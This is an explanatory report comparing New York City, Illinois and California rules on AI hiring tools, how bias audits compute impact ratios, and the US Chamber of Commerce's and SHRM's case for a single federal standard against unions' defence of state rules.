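# State and local laws on AI in hiring, and employers' case for a single federal standard

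## What New York City, Illinois and California require of employers

Many employers in the United States use software to screen, score and rank job applicants. The simplest programs search résumés for keywords. Others rate a recorded interview or an online game, predict how well an applicant would do in the job, or sort thousands of applications into the order a recruiter will read them. New York City, Illinois and California each regulate employers' use of such software. The US Chamber of Commerce and SHRM, the association of human resources professionals, want a single national standard to replace rules like these, while unions, civil rights advocates and many state officials want to keep them.

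The rules build on older civil rights law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more workers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, it has also covered disparate impact, or discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, explains that the worker has traditionally had to show that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The employer's answer matters a good deal in cases about hiring software. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in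 the Digital Age*, writes that the one legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

The federal government has been backing away from this doctrine. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office would limit such liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and the opinion neither repeals that law nor binds the courts. But they can expect less federal help, so a state's own ban on discriminatory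 effects matters more than it did a few years ago.

How much states can require of employers depends on Congress, because federal law can displace state or local law, which is called federal preemption. A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which does not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so an employer in Illinois must pay the state's higher rate. Title VII is mostly a floor too. If Congress set a ceiling on notice requirements for hiring software, an employer that gave the federal notice would not have to give applicants in Chicago any further notice.

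### Illinois: the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act

Illinois legislated first, with a narrow law on video interviews that took effect on January 1, 2020. The law, published in the Illinois Compiled Statutes as the *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (2023), applies to an employer of any size that asks applicants for a job based in Illinois to record a video interview and then uses AI to analyze the recording. It does not cover software that reads résumés or scores a written test.

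Before the interview, the employer must tell the applicant that AI may analyze the video, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses to evaluate applicants, and obtain consent. If the applicant refuses, the employer may not run the analysis, but the act does not require it to interview that person some other way. The employer may share the video only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to evaluate the applicant. If the applicant asks, the employer must delete the recording within 30 days and tell everyone who received a copy to delete theirs, including any backups.

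Illinois added a reporting duty in 2022. An employer that relies solely on the AI analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview must record the race and ethnicity of applicants who get one, those who do not, and those it hires. Each December it must send the figures to the state's Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity, which must tell the governor and legislature by July whether the figures show racial bias.

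Letters to lawmakers from the department's director, Richards (2023) and Richards (2024), said that no employer had reported any data for the years ending in November 2022 and November 2023. The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) gives the same result for the following year. The word "solely" probably explains much of this, since employers don't have to report if a recruiter reviews the software's picks before sending invitations. Some employers may also have ignored the requirement. The lack of reports doesn't show which employers were exempt and which broke the law, and the state has little means of finding out, because the act names no enforcing agency and sets no penalty. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Seeks to Impose Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*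 pointed out the missing enforcement clause and warned that leaving "artificial intelligence" undefined could lead to inconsistent application.

### New York City: Local Law 144

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers far more software. It regulates automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which are computational processes built on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI whose scores, classifications or recommendations substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers and employment agencies may not use an AEDT in the city without an independent bias audit from the past year, a public summary of the results, and notice to candidates. The law took effect in January 2023, and the city began enforcing it on July 5 of that year.

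Whether the law covers a tool depends largely on the meaning of "substantially assist," which the city defined by regulation. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists three situations that meet the test: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, such as a recruiter's opinion. The law applies, for example, if a company gives a software score 40 percent of the weight in its decision, an interview 30 percent and experience 30 percent. If the company changes the score and the interview to 35 percent each, the law no longer covers the tool unless someone uses the score to overrule the other criteria. The employer chooses those weights and need not publish them, so it is hard for an applicant to know whether the law covers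 a given tool.

Under the rule, a tool is an AEDT only if a computer also chose at least some of the inputs, or set how much they count, to improve the tool's accuracy. A checklist whose points a manager fixed by hand is therefore not an AEDT, even if it rejects people automatically.

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains where the law applies. The job must be at least partly at an office in the city, a fully remote job must be attached to a city office, or an employment agency using the tool must be located in the city. The law protects only people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion, so an employer needs no audit to run software over a résumé bank and decide whom to invite to apply.

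The employer, not the vendor that built the tool, is responsible for the audit, though a vendor can commission one audit for many customers. The auditor cannot have helped build, sell or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP does not keep a list of approved auditors.

An audit normally uses historical data, which are records of how the tool treated real candidates. Several employers can pool their data. A company already using the tool may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data, but a first-time user may rely entirely on data from other companies. The employers in the pool need not have been hiring for the same kind of job, so the pooled result can be satisfactory even when the result at a particular company is poor. If there are too few historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor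 may use test data but must explain why. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or specified what test data should look like. It forbids auditors to use software to guess an applicant's race or sex, and the summary reports only the number of people who did not state theirs.

Employers must post the summary on the employment section of their website, or link to it there, and keep it up for six months after they last use the tool. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rates and ratios for every group.

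Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and must list the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. For job applicants, a notice on the company's careers page is enough, and it need not mention a particular position. Once the notice has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool for jobs it posts later without waiting again. Candidates can also find out, on the website or within 30 days of a written request, what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them.

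The statute also requires the notice to let a candidate request "an alternative selection process or accommodation". DCWP's rule requires instructions on how to ask for an alternative "if available", but expressly does not require employers to provide one, so candidates have no right under the statute to have a person read their application instead. A candidate with a disability may still be entitled to a reasonable accommodation under other laws.

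The statute allows fines of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. The Rules of the City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* sets the usual fines at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 after that, with higher amounts for the first two if the employer defaults. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify a candidate. Using an unaudited tool for 30 days could thus cost an employer up to $44,000 under the statute, before any fines over notices, which would matter more to a small firm than to a large one. The city may rarely collect such fines, however. DCWP had received only two complaints about AEDTs in the period that a December 2025 state audit reviewed, according to Hoodline (2026).

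DCWP enforces only the audit, summary and notice requirements. It refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and Local Law 144 does not limit any right a candidate has to sue.

### What a bias audit calculates

For a tool that advances or rejects people, the auditor begins with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Take a tool that has screened 1,000 applicants:

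| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 180 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 90 | 22.5% | 0.75 |

The obvious benchmark is the four-fifths guideline in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978). Federal agencies have generally taken a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio here is below 0.80, and it would have reached that level if the tool had advanced 96 women instead of 90.

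Under Local Law 144, the employer must publish the impact ratio of 0.75 but may keep using the tool. The city has set no minimum ratio, and DCWP confirms in its FAQ that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant's lawyer might use the published ratio as evidence.

The ratio alone does not show how likely such a gap is to arise by chance. With 1,000 applicants, the gap in the table is about 2.6 standard errors, which would be unusual if the tool treated men and women alike. If it had advanced 18 of 60 men and 9 of 40 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Readers can work this out from the counts in the public summary, though few job applicants will do so.

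Auditors repeat the calculation for race and ethnicity and for combinations of the two with sex, which can show disparities that sex alone does not. In the example that accompanies DCWP's rule, women have an impact ratio of 0.979, close to parity, while the ratio is 0.806 for Black men and 0.789 for Native American women, of whom there are only 17 in the data. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as Native American women do here, if the summary justifies the omission and still gives the group's size and selection rate. The required calculations do not cover age or disability.

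Many tools give everyone a score and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. In DCWP's example of a "culture fit" score, 54.3 percent of men and 44.7 percent of women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82.

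This method can miss disparities in who gets interviewed, because employers rarely interview everyone who scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the required impact ratio is 1.00. It is still 1.00 if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten.

Both federal reference points for these audits are now in doubt. The EEOC plans to rescind its Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths figure, and the National Law Review noted a projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. By October the plan had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York City's calculations would not change, because the city sets no threshold. A second proposal could cause the city more difficulty. Local Law 144 takes its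 race, ethnicity and sex categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that larger employers file with the federal government, and in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the report. If it does, the city's law will refer to categories that no federal rule requires anyone to report, and the city may have to write its own list.

### Illinois: HB 3773

Illinois passed another law on the subject, HB 3773, which the governor signed in August 2024. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The law amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general discrimination law, which covers almost any employer with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year. HB 3773 does not require an audit.

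Illinois defines AI much more broadly than New York City does. *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law* (Gage, Evans and colleagues, 2026) quotes the statute, which covers any machine-based system that works out from its input what predictions, content, recommendations or decisions to produce. The definition applies no matter how heavily the employer weighs the output. A chatbot that summarizes résumés for a recruiter plausibly qualifies, though it might well fall outside New York City's Local Law 144.

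Illinois bars employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on the basis of a protected class, as quoted in Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024). The compliance publisher J. J. Keller reads the ban as covering unintentional as well as intentional discrimination. That is the natural reading of "effect", but the text sets no ratio or other test for how large an effect must be. The law covers more protected classes than a New York audit does, including age, disability, military status and pregnancy. Miletich's *Illinois civil rights safeguard bill awaits Pritzker's signature* reported that in July 2026 a separate bill to write disparate impact standards into the Human Rights Act as a whole was waiting for the governor's signature.

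The law also bars employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class. American neighborhoods are often segregated by race, so software that favors some addresses can end up sorting applicants by race even if it has no data on race. This ban covers only the use of ZIP codes as a proxy. An employer that prefers applicants with a short commute might argue that the preference improves attendance, but if AI applies it and the effect is discriminatory, the broader ban could still apply.

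Finally, employers must give notice that they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and similar decisions. The statute requires notice to "an employee", as summarized in *Illinois Puts Up Guardrails on AI in Employment Decisions* (Cardman, 2024). Most commentators assume that applicants must get notice too, which makes sense because the law covers recruitment, but an employer could argue from the wording that they need not.

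The legislature left the details of the notice to the Illinois Department of Human Rights. On May 15, 2026, four and a half months after the duty began, the department published draft rules on when and how employers must give notice, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026). The draft would have required notices to describe how the employer uses the technology and what kinds of data go into its decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Within weeks the department withdrew the draft and canceled the public hearing. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) notes that the duty to give notice remains in force. No new draft appears to have followed. Illinois employers must therefore give notice without rules on what it should contain, and cautious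 ones will probably work from the withdrawn draft.

HB 3773 has no schedule of fines. Illinois treats a breach as a civil rights violation under its Human Rights Act. The worker files a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights, and the case can go on to the Human Rights Commission or to court, where remedies include back pay, damages and attorney's fees. An employer whose software has turned away many people faces greater potential liability than under New York's penalty schedule, but someone must first prove discrimination.

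### California: the Civil Rights Council rules

California's rules, which took effect on October 1, 2025, are regulations under an existing statute, the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The state's Civil Rights Council wrote them to specify how the act applies to software. They cover employers with five or more employees.

California's rules cover any automated-decision system (ADS), a computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. The system can use AI, ordinary statistics or a fixed algorithm. The council's examples include résumé screening, tests in the form of games or puzzles, analysis of an applicant's voice or facial expressions, and the targeting of job advertisements at particular groups. Spreadsheets, word processors and similar programs are exempt unless they make the decision themselves. Unlike New York City's law, the rules apply even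 if the system is one minor factor among many, and they cover people who never applied because the software never showed them the advertisement.

California's rules prohibit employers from using an automated-decision system that discriminates on any ground protected by the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, subject to the usual defenses. The prohibition extends to proxies, defined as characteristics closely correlated with a protected ground, so it is broader than Illinois's provision on ZIP codes. A test of reaction time or dexterity may screen out people with certain disabilities, and under the rules the employer may have to offer an accommodation, such as a different form of assessment. Employers don't have to commission an audit, publish an impact ratio or disclose that they use the software.

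California treats vendors differently than New York City does. Its rules count an employer's agent as an employer under the act, and define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer in a function that employers traditionally perform, such as screening applicants, including through an ADS. This follows *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court held that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable for discrimination it commits as an employer's agent. A company that screens applicants for a client fits the definition well. It is less clear whether a company fits if it only sells a program that the client sets up and runs, and courts will have to decide.

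Employers must keep applications, selection criteria and automated-decision system (ADS) data for at least four years. ADS data include the system's inputs and outputs and any data used to customize it for that employer. A rejected applicant would need these records to calculate an impact ratio, and an employer would need them to defend itself. Since a vendor may hold much of the material, employers have reason to specify in the contract who keeps it.

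Testing is voluntary, but when someone brings a claim, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and what the employer did about it. If an employer traced the 0.75 ratio in the audit above to a criterion irrelevant to the job and removed that criterion, it would have evidence in its favor. If it ignored the result and kept using the tool, it would have given the applicant evidence against it. An employer that never tested must explain why. California has not said how much testing is enough, so testing does not provide a safe harbor, a rule that would shield a company from some claims once it had met a stated standard.

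California's Civil Rights Department enforces the state's rules. It investigates complaints and can sue. Workers can also get a right-to-sue notice from the department and go to court themselves to seek back pay, damages and attorney's fees.

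## The employers' case for one national standard

A retailer that ranks résumés with the same software in Manhattan, Chicago and Los Angeles may need a bias audit for its New York jobs, a notice to workers in Illinois and four years of records in California. The US Chamber of Commerce and SHRM both want to replace these differing rules with a single national standard. The Chamber mainly wants Congress to stop states from writing laws aimed at AI, while SHRM wants a federal law on AI at work, with a few binding duties and a large voluntary part.

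### The Chamber's campaign against state AI laws

In May 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Colorado's governor to veto Senate Bill 205, the country's first broad AI law, arguing that nobody had checked whether existing law left a gap. The governor signed it. By June 2025 the Chamber was backing a House committee's proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Michael Richards (2025), then a policy director at the Chamber, argued that the moratorium would give Congress time to write a federal framework. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

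In December, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised President Trump for an executive order against state AI laws and urged Congress to make the policy permanent. In March, the Chamber (2026) welcomed the White House's legislative framework as a way to prevent "a 50-state patchwork".

Bradley (2025), the Chamber's chief policy officer, wrote that state attorneys general could go on enforcing state discrimination laws during a pause "so long as those laws apply to all technologies, not just AI". Under that test, a state's general ban on job discrimination would remain enforceable, but New York City's audit requirement would not, because it applies only to certain software. Employers would still be liable for discriminatory tools, but applicants would lose the published audits that might have led them to suspect discrimination.

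Crenshaw and Richards (2025), both writing for the Chamber, count more than 1,100 AI-related bills introduced in the states in 2025, and argue that a company operating nationwide effectively has to follow the most restrictive state's rules. They estimate that California's new rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions will cost a small business there nearly $16,000 a year. Complying doesn't cost a small firm much less than a large one, and a $16,000 cost would be $1,600 per worker at a firm of ten but $16 at a firm of a thousand. A large company can also survive a lawsuit that might ruin a small one. The Chamber argues that small firms therefore go without the software, while their larger competitors use it to screen applicants faster and more cheaply.

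The Chamber surveyed 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees in June 2025, and TechInformed reports that 65 percent were concerned that fragmented regulation would raise their litigation and compliance costs. Crenshaw and Richards add that a third of owners would scale back their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's, and that another fifth would be less likely to use it at all. These answers were predictions, made before either California's hiring rules or Illinois's HB 3773 took effect. Meanwhile, the share of small firms using generative AI had risen from 23 percent in 2023 to 58 percent.

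Most of the Chamber's complaints concern AI rules in general. The 1,100 bills cover AI in any field, and a bill that dies in committee costs an employer very little. The CHRO Association's *AI Regulatory Report*, from a group of chief human resources officers, puts the number of states with rules focused mainly on workplace AI at "only a handful". The $16,000 estimate is for rules from California's privacy regulator, which apply to employment among other fields, not for the Civil Rights Council's hiring rules. In the Chamber's October 2026 testimony to the New York City Council, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected to bills on chatbots, deepfakes, whistleblower rewards and outside validation of AI systems, but did not mention Local Law 144.

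Ben Ebbink of Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, told SHRM in December 2025 that companies hiring in several states face different definitions, conflicting notice rules and growing duties to test for bias. Brad Kelley of Littler, which also represents employers, told Congress that rushed state legislation was becoming "increasingly unworkable", according to Littler's *Congressional Witnesses Split On AI Regulation, State Laws Stumble* (2026).

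Tomkowitz argues for the Chamber that governments should settle their standards before they enforce them. This general complaint fits Illinois's hiring law very well, because the state still has no rules on what the law's notice must contain. That is harder on a small firm without a lawyer than on a large one. Illinois could fix the problem by finishing its rules, though, and a federal agency could be just as late with its own.

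The litigation argument is weaker for hiring than it first looks, because workers in Illinois and California could sue over discriminatory hiring before either state regulated hiring software. Illinois has added failure to give notice as a ground for a claim, but someone who alleges that a tool is biased still has to prove discrimination.

The small-business argument also supports the patchwork argument less than the Chamber suggests. Crenshaw and Richards imagine a local coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand across state lines. But a café whose staff all work in Peoria has to follow Illinois law and can ignore New York City's. Differences between state laws matter to firms that hire in several states, and these are mostly larger firms, although some small ones now hire remote workers in other states. The Peoria café would benefit from a lighter rule, but not from a uniform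 rule as strict as the one Illinois has now.

### The Chamber's estimate of lost jobs

In November 2025 Crenshaw and Richards published the Chamber's estimate of what Colorado's 2024 act would cost if it applied nationwide. The Chamber used a model from REMI, a company whose software estimates how changes in business costs or productivity affect prices, investment and employment. The Chamber followed the method of *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a study of Colorado from the Common Sense Institute, a think tank that calls itself nonpartisan and "a leading voice for free enterprise". The table gives the Chamber's two national estimates, then the main ones for Colorado.

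| Area | Assumption | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Small firms' AI investment slows by 0.17% | 92,000 jobs |
| United States | Productivity is 1% lower | Up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030 |
| Colorado, six industries | Production costs rise by 1% | About 40,000 jobs and $4 billion of GDP in 2030 |
| Colorado, technology sector | The sector's growth falls by 40% | 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion of GDP in 2030 |
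| Colorado, human resources only | Spending on HR technology rises by 10% | 1,480 jobs and $171 million of GDP in 2030 |

The results depend on the numbers in the middle column, which nobody measured under an AI law. Young and colleagues chose a 1 percent rise in costs partly because they had little data and partly to show that even a small burden would do damage. More than four-fifths of the 40,000 job losses they project from that rise are in health care, real estate and finance, where the act would have covered decisions about patients, tenants and borrowers.

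The largest national figure, 713,000 jobs, is weaker still, because it is the modeled effect of an assumed 1 percent loss in productivity. In the Colorado study, Young and colleagues took the 1 percent from a paper on Florida by the James Madison Institute, a think tank that had also assumed it, and ran it through the model for Colorado. They call it an assumption and explain that it stands for productivity growth that a state misses out on. Crenshaw and Richards are therefore wrong to write that the study "projects a 1% decline in productivity" as a result of the law. The estimate is not evidence that rules like Colorado's would cause such a loss.

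The estimate of 92,000 jobs is hard to interpret because Crenshaw and Richards do not explain where the 0.17 percent comes from. If it is a share of what small firms invest in AI, and the effect scales evenly, then all of that investment would support about 54 million jobs, roughly a third of the American total. That can't be right, so the 0.17 percent presumably refers to something else.

The last row is the most relevant to hiring laws. Young and colleagues start from figures by the research firm Gartner, which put average HR spending at $2,810 per employee a year, 8.4 percent of it on technology. A 10 percent increase in that technology spending is about $24 per employee. They take the 10 percent from a study of how many work tasks language models could affect, which did not measure compliance costs, and they give 5 percent as the low end of a reasonable range. Even at 10 percent, the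 job loss is less than 4 percent of the 40,000 jobs that the Chamber cites for Colorado.

Colorado's act was also unrepresentative of the laws in New York City and Illinois. It covered lending, housing, insurance and health care as well as jobs, and it put duties on the developers of AI systems. Employers would have had to assess their systems every year, explain adverse decisions and allow appeals to a human reviewer. New York City's law requires an annual audit that is comparably burdensome to the assessment, but neither it nor Illinois's law requires the explanation or the appeal. But Colorado exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the risk assessments, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, whereas Illinois's HB 3773 covers employers with a single worker.

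The act never took effect. Colorado repealed and replaced it in May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), and the new law has no separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The Colorado Sun's opinion piece *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), which the Colorado Chamber of Commerce reposted in June, still cited the estimates of $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs.

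Those two numbers have some data behind them. Young and colleagues cite research on the European Union's data protection law, after which venture capital deals in Europe became at least 17 percent rarer and the average deal raised about 40 percent less. This is decent evidence that broad regulation can deter investment in young technology companies. But Young and colleagues apply the 40 percent to the growth of Colorado's whole technology sector, which is a large extrapolation, and the finding has little bearing on a warehouse that has to tell applicants about its screening software. They also leave out most effects on consumers, so the study counts no benefit to people the act would have protected from biased decisions.

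### SHRM's framework

In December 2025, SHRM argued that if the federal government took over AI governance, it had to "fully assume responsibility" for national workplace standards. A moratorium without such standards would not meet this condition. SHRM published eight principles in March 2026 and expanded them in May in *The Path Forward* (2026), which calls them pillars.

SHRM first asks Congress to update federal workplace laws to address AI explicitly. For most uses, employers would follow voluntary standards based on those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a guide to finding and controlling the risks of an AI system. SHRM gives the example of a logistics company that checks its screening tool for biased training data, audits the results periodically, asks the vendor for documentation and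 has managers review the rankings. New York City already requires a similar audit, but SHRM would let companies decide whether to do one.

SHRM accepts that "targeted transparency and human oversight" would be mandatory for high-risk AI, which it defines as AI reasonably likely to materially affect hiring, promotion, termination or pay. In its example, a retailer tells employees that AI helps to assess them for promotion, and regional managers make the final decision. The March principles also included appeal rights. The May version omits them from its definition of this pillar, though the retailer's employees still get "an opportunity to challenge decisions".

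The safe harbor would matter most to employers' lawyers. It would protect employers that followed recognized standards in good faith from some federal claims, "including certain discrimination claims". SHRM describes a group of 12 restaurants that uses a vendor's software to screen applicants for jobs as cooks and servers. The group confirms that the vendor follows recognized standards, has managers review the rankings, keeps records and documents its efforts to reduce bias. If a rejected applicant sues, the group can point to these steps, which would protect it more firmly than bias testing does in California.

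SHRM also wants to limit disclosure and paperwork. Employers would not have to make a separate disclosure for each AI-assisted decision, or report information they can't readily get from a vendor. The disclosure limit has some precedent in current law, since New York City already accepts a general notice on a careers page. The remaining pillars cover retraining, a formal role for employers and other experts in writing federal guidance, and lighter expectations for small firms. For instance, a landscaping company with 75 employees could rely on its vendor's documents instead of running technical audits.

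SHRM cites its own survey to show why small firms need help. The survey found that 60 percent of organizations with at least 5,000 workers use AI in HR, compared with 35 percent of those with 100 to 499 and 33 percent of those with 2 to 99. Compliance costs may have little to do with this gap. Among organizations that don't use AI for any work, 67 percent said they did not know what it could do for them, which was the most common reason. SHRM lists concerns about transparency and accuracy next, then shortages of resources and data. Regulation is not among the main barriers it names, which weakens the Chamber's claim that state laws keep these tools from small firms.

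SHRM also counted 19 states with laws or regulations on employers' use of AI as of February 2026, and 57 percent of HR professionals working in those states did not know about them. This supports the case for one national rule, which would be easier to learn. The same figure suggests that many employers are spending little on compliance, since people rarely budget for laws they don't know about.

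None of the eight pillars expressly asks Congress to preempt state law. SHRM probably came closest in its March principles, which call for a consistent federal framework that "ensures uniform enforcement". In June 2026 SHRM welcomed several themes in a draft House bill but did not mention its preemption clause. That clause would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, and SHRM's *Midterm Election Results Will Produce Host of Proposed Laws* (2026) expects AI to be "top of mind" there. Still, SHRM's plan seems to need preemption. If New York City could keep its audit requirement and Illinois its notice requirement, the retailer with stores in both places would have to follow the federal framework as well as both of those rules.

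### Whether a voluntary standard would replace duties with advice

Unions and worker advocates fear that a national standard would remove more protections than it added. The AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of 64 unions, told members of the House that preemption would strip communities of the ability to protect workers. Speakers at an April 2026 event warned that a federal standard could become a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026). The objection is strongest against a standard that is mostly voluntary. If Congress displaced New York City's audit requirement and adopted SHRM's plan, employers there could ignore NIST's advice on testing, though they would lose the safe harbor.

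SHRM answers that employers would remain accountable under federal civil rights law, and that high-risk uses, including hiring, would carry mandatory safeguards. These safeguards have some value. They would require a person to review the software's recommendation, which New York City, Illinois and California do not, and would give applicants in states with no AI rules a right to notice.

SHRM's promise about civil rights law is weaker. SHRM writes that employers "must prevent intentional discrimination" and that workers would keep their protection against it, but the usual worry about hiring software is unintended discriminatory effects. Suppose a company's own tests gave women an impact ratio of 0.75, a result that a New York City audit would make public. Under SHRM's plan, the company could keep it private. If a rejected woman brought a disparate impact claim under Title VII, the safe harbor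 might defeat it, depending on which discrimination claims Congress chose to cover. The safe harbor applies only to federal claims, so she could still sue under California or Illinois law unless Congress had displaced those laws too.

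## The case for state and local rules, and New York's enforcement record

New York State banned racial discrimination in hiring in 1945, nineteen years before Congress did, and Congress left such laws in force when it passed Title VII. Section 708 provides that nothing in Title VII frees an employer from a duty or penalty under "any present or future law of any State or political subdivision of a State". Cities are political subdivisions, so Title VII does not displace Local Law 144. The only exceptions are laws that require or permit something Title VII forbids, such as old state rules barring women from jobs with heavy lifting. In 1987 the Supreme Court relied partly on this clause in *California Federal Savings and Loan Association v. Guerra* to let California require employers to give pregnant workers leave that federal law did not require.

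Supporters of state and local rules want Congress to treat hiring software the same way, by setting minimum standards that states can add to. The AFL-CIO opposes preemption because it would stop communities from protecting workers. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), from the office of New York City's elected Public Advocate, cites Local Law 144 as an example of states and cities acting when Congress has passed no broad law.

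A federal minimum that states could exceed would still leave employers with the patchwork of rules they complain about, and Congress doesn't always let states go further. Since 1974 it has displaced most state regulation of private employers' benefit plans, largely so that national companies could run one plan everywhere. Defenders of state and local rules therefore can't rely on tradition alone and must also show that applicants would lose something if federal law barred stricter rules.

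### The federal retreat from disparate impact

If Congress displaced the state rules, applicants would depend more on federal agencies that no longer pursue disparate impact claims. President Trump's April 2025 executive order aimed to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using the theory in their civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports. The EEOC files few lawsuits of any kind. Littler (2026) counted about 97 nationwide on substantive issues in the year to September 2026.

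Workers can still bring their own disparate impact claims, but these would be much harder to win if judges adopted the reasoning in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII requires an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The office would presume that selection methods such as aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related, and would hold an employer liable only if a method had no plausible connection to the job. The worker would have to show from the start of the case that the specific practice caused the disparity, and would also have to prove that an alternative with a smaller disparate impact served the employer just as well, taking cost into account.

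Suppose a woman sues over software that advances 30 percent of men and 22.5 percent of women. Under the traditional reading, the employer would have to show that the software's score measures something the job requires. Under the office's reading, the employer would probably argue that a résumé score is like an aptitude test, and she would have to show that the score had no plausible connection to the work, which is true of few scores.

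The office worries mainly that employers who fear these lawsuits will hire by race to even out their numbers. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outscored the others. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance", according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

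Charlotte Burrows, Jenny Yang and other former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on July 1, which Husch Blackwell summarizes in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that Title VII has always forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, which refers to effects. They add that the office offers no evidence that the usual reading pushes employers into race-based decisions. They call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. The National Women's Law Center warns in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that the office's changes would make it easier to exclude capable workers.

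The former officials have the stronger textual argument. "Business necessity" is a strange phrase for Congress to have chosen if any plausible connection to the job were enough. *Ricci* also helps them somewhat, because the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had violated Title VII. The law therefore already penalizes the conduct that worries the office. But the office may still win in court. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and the office wants Title VII limited in the same way. Burrows and the others reply that *Callais* was about drawing congressional districts by race, a very different matter.

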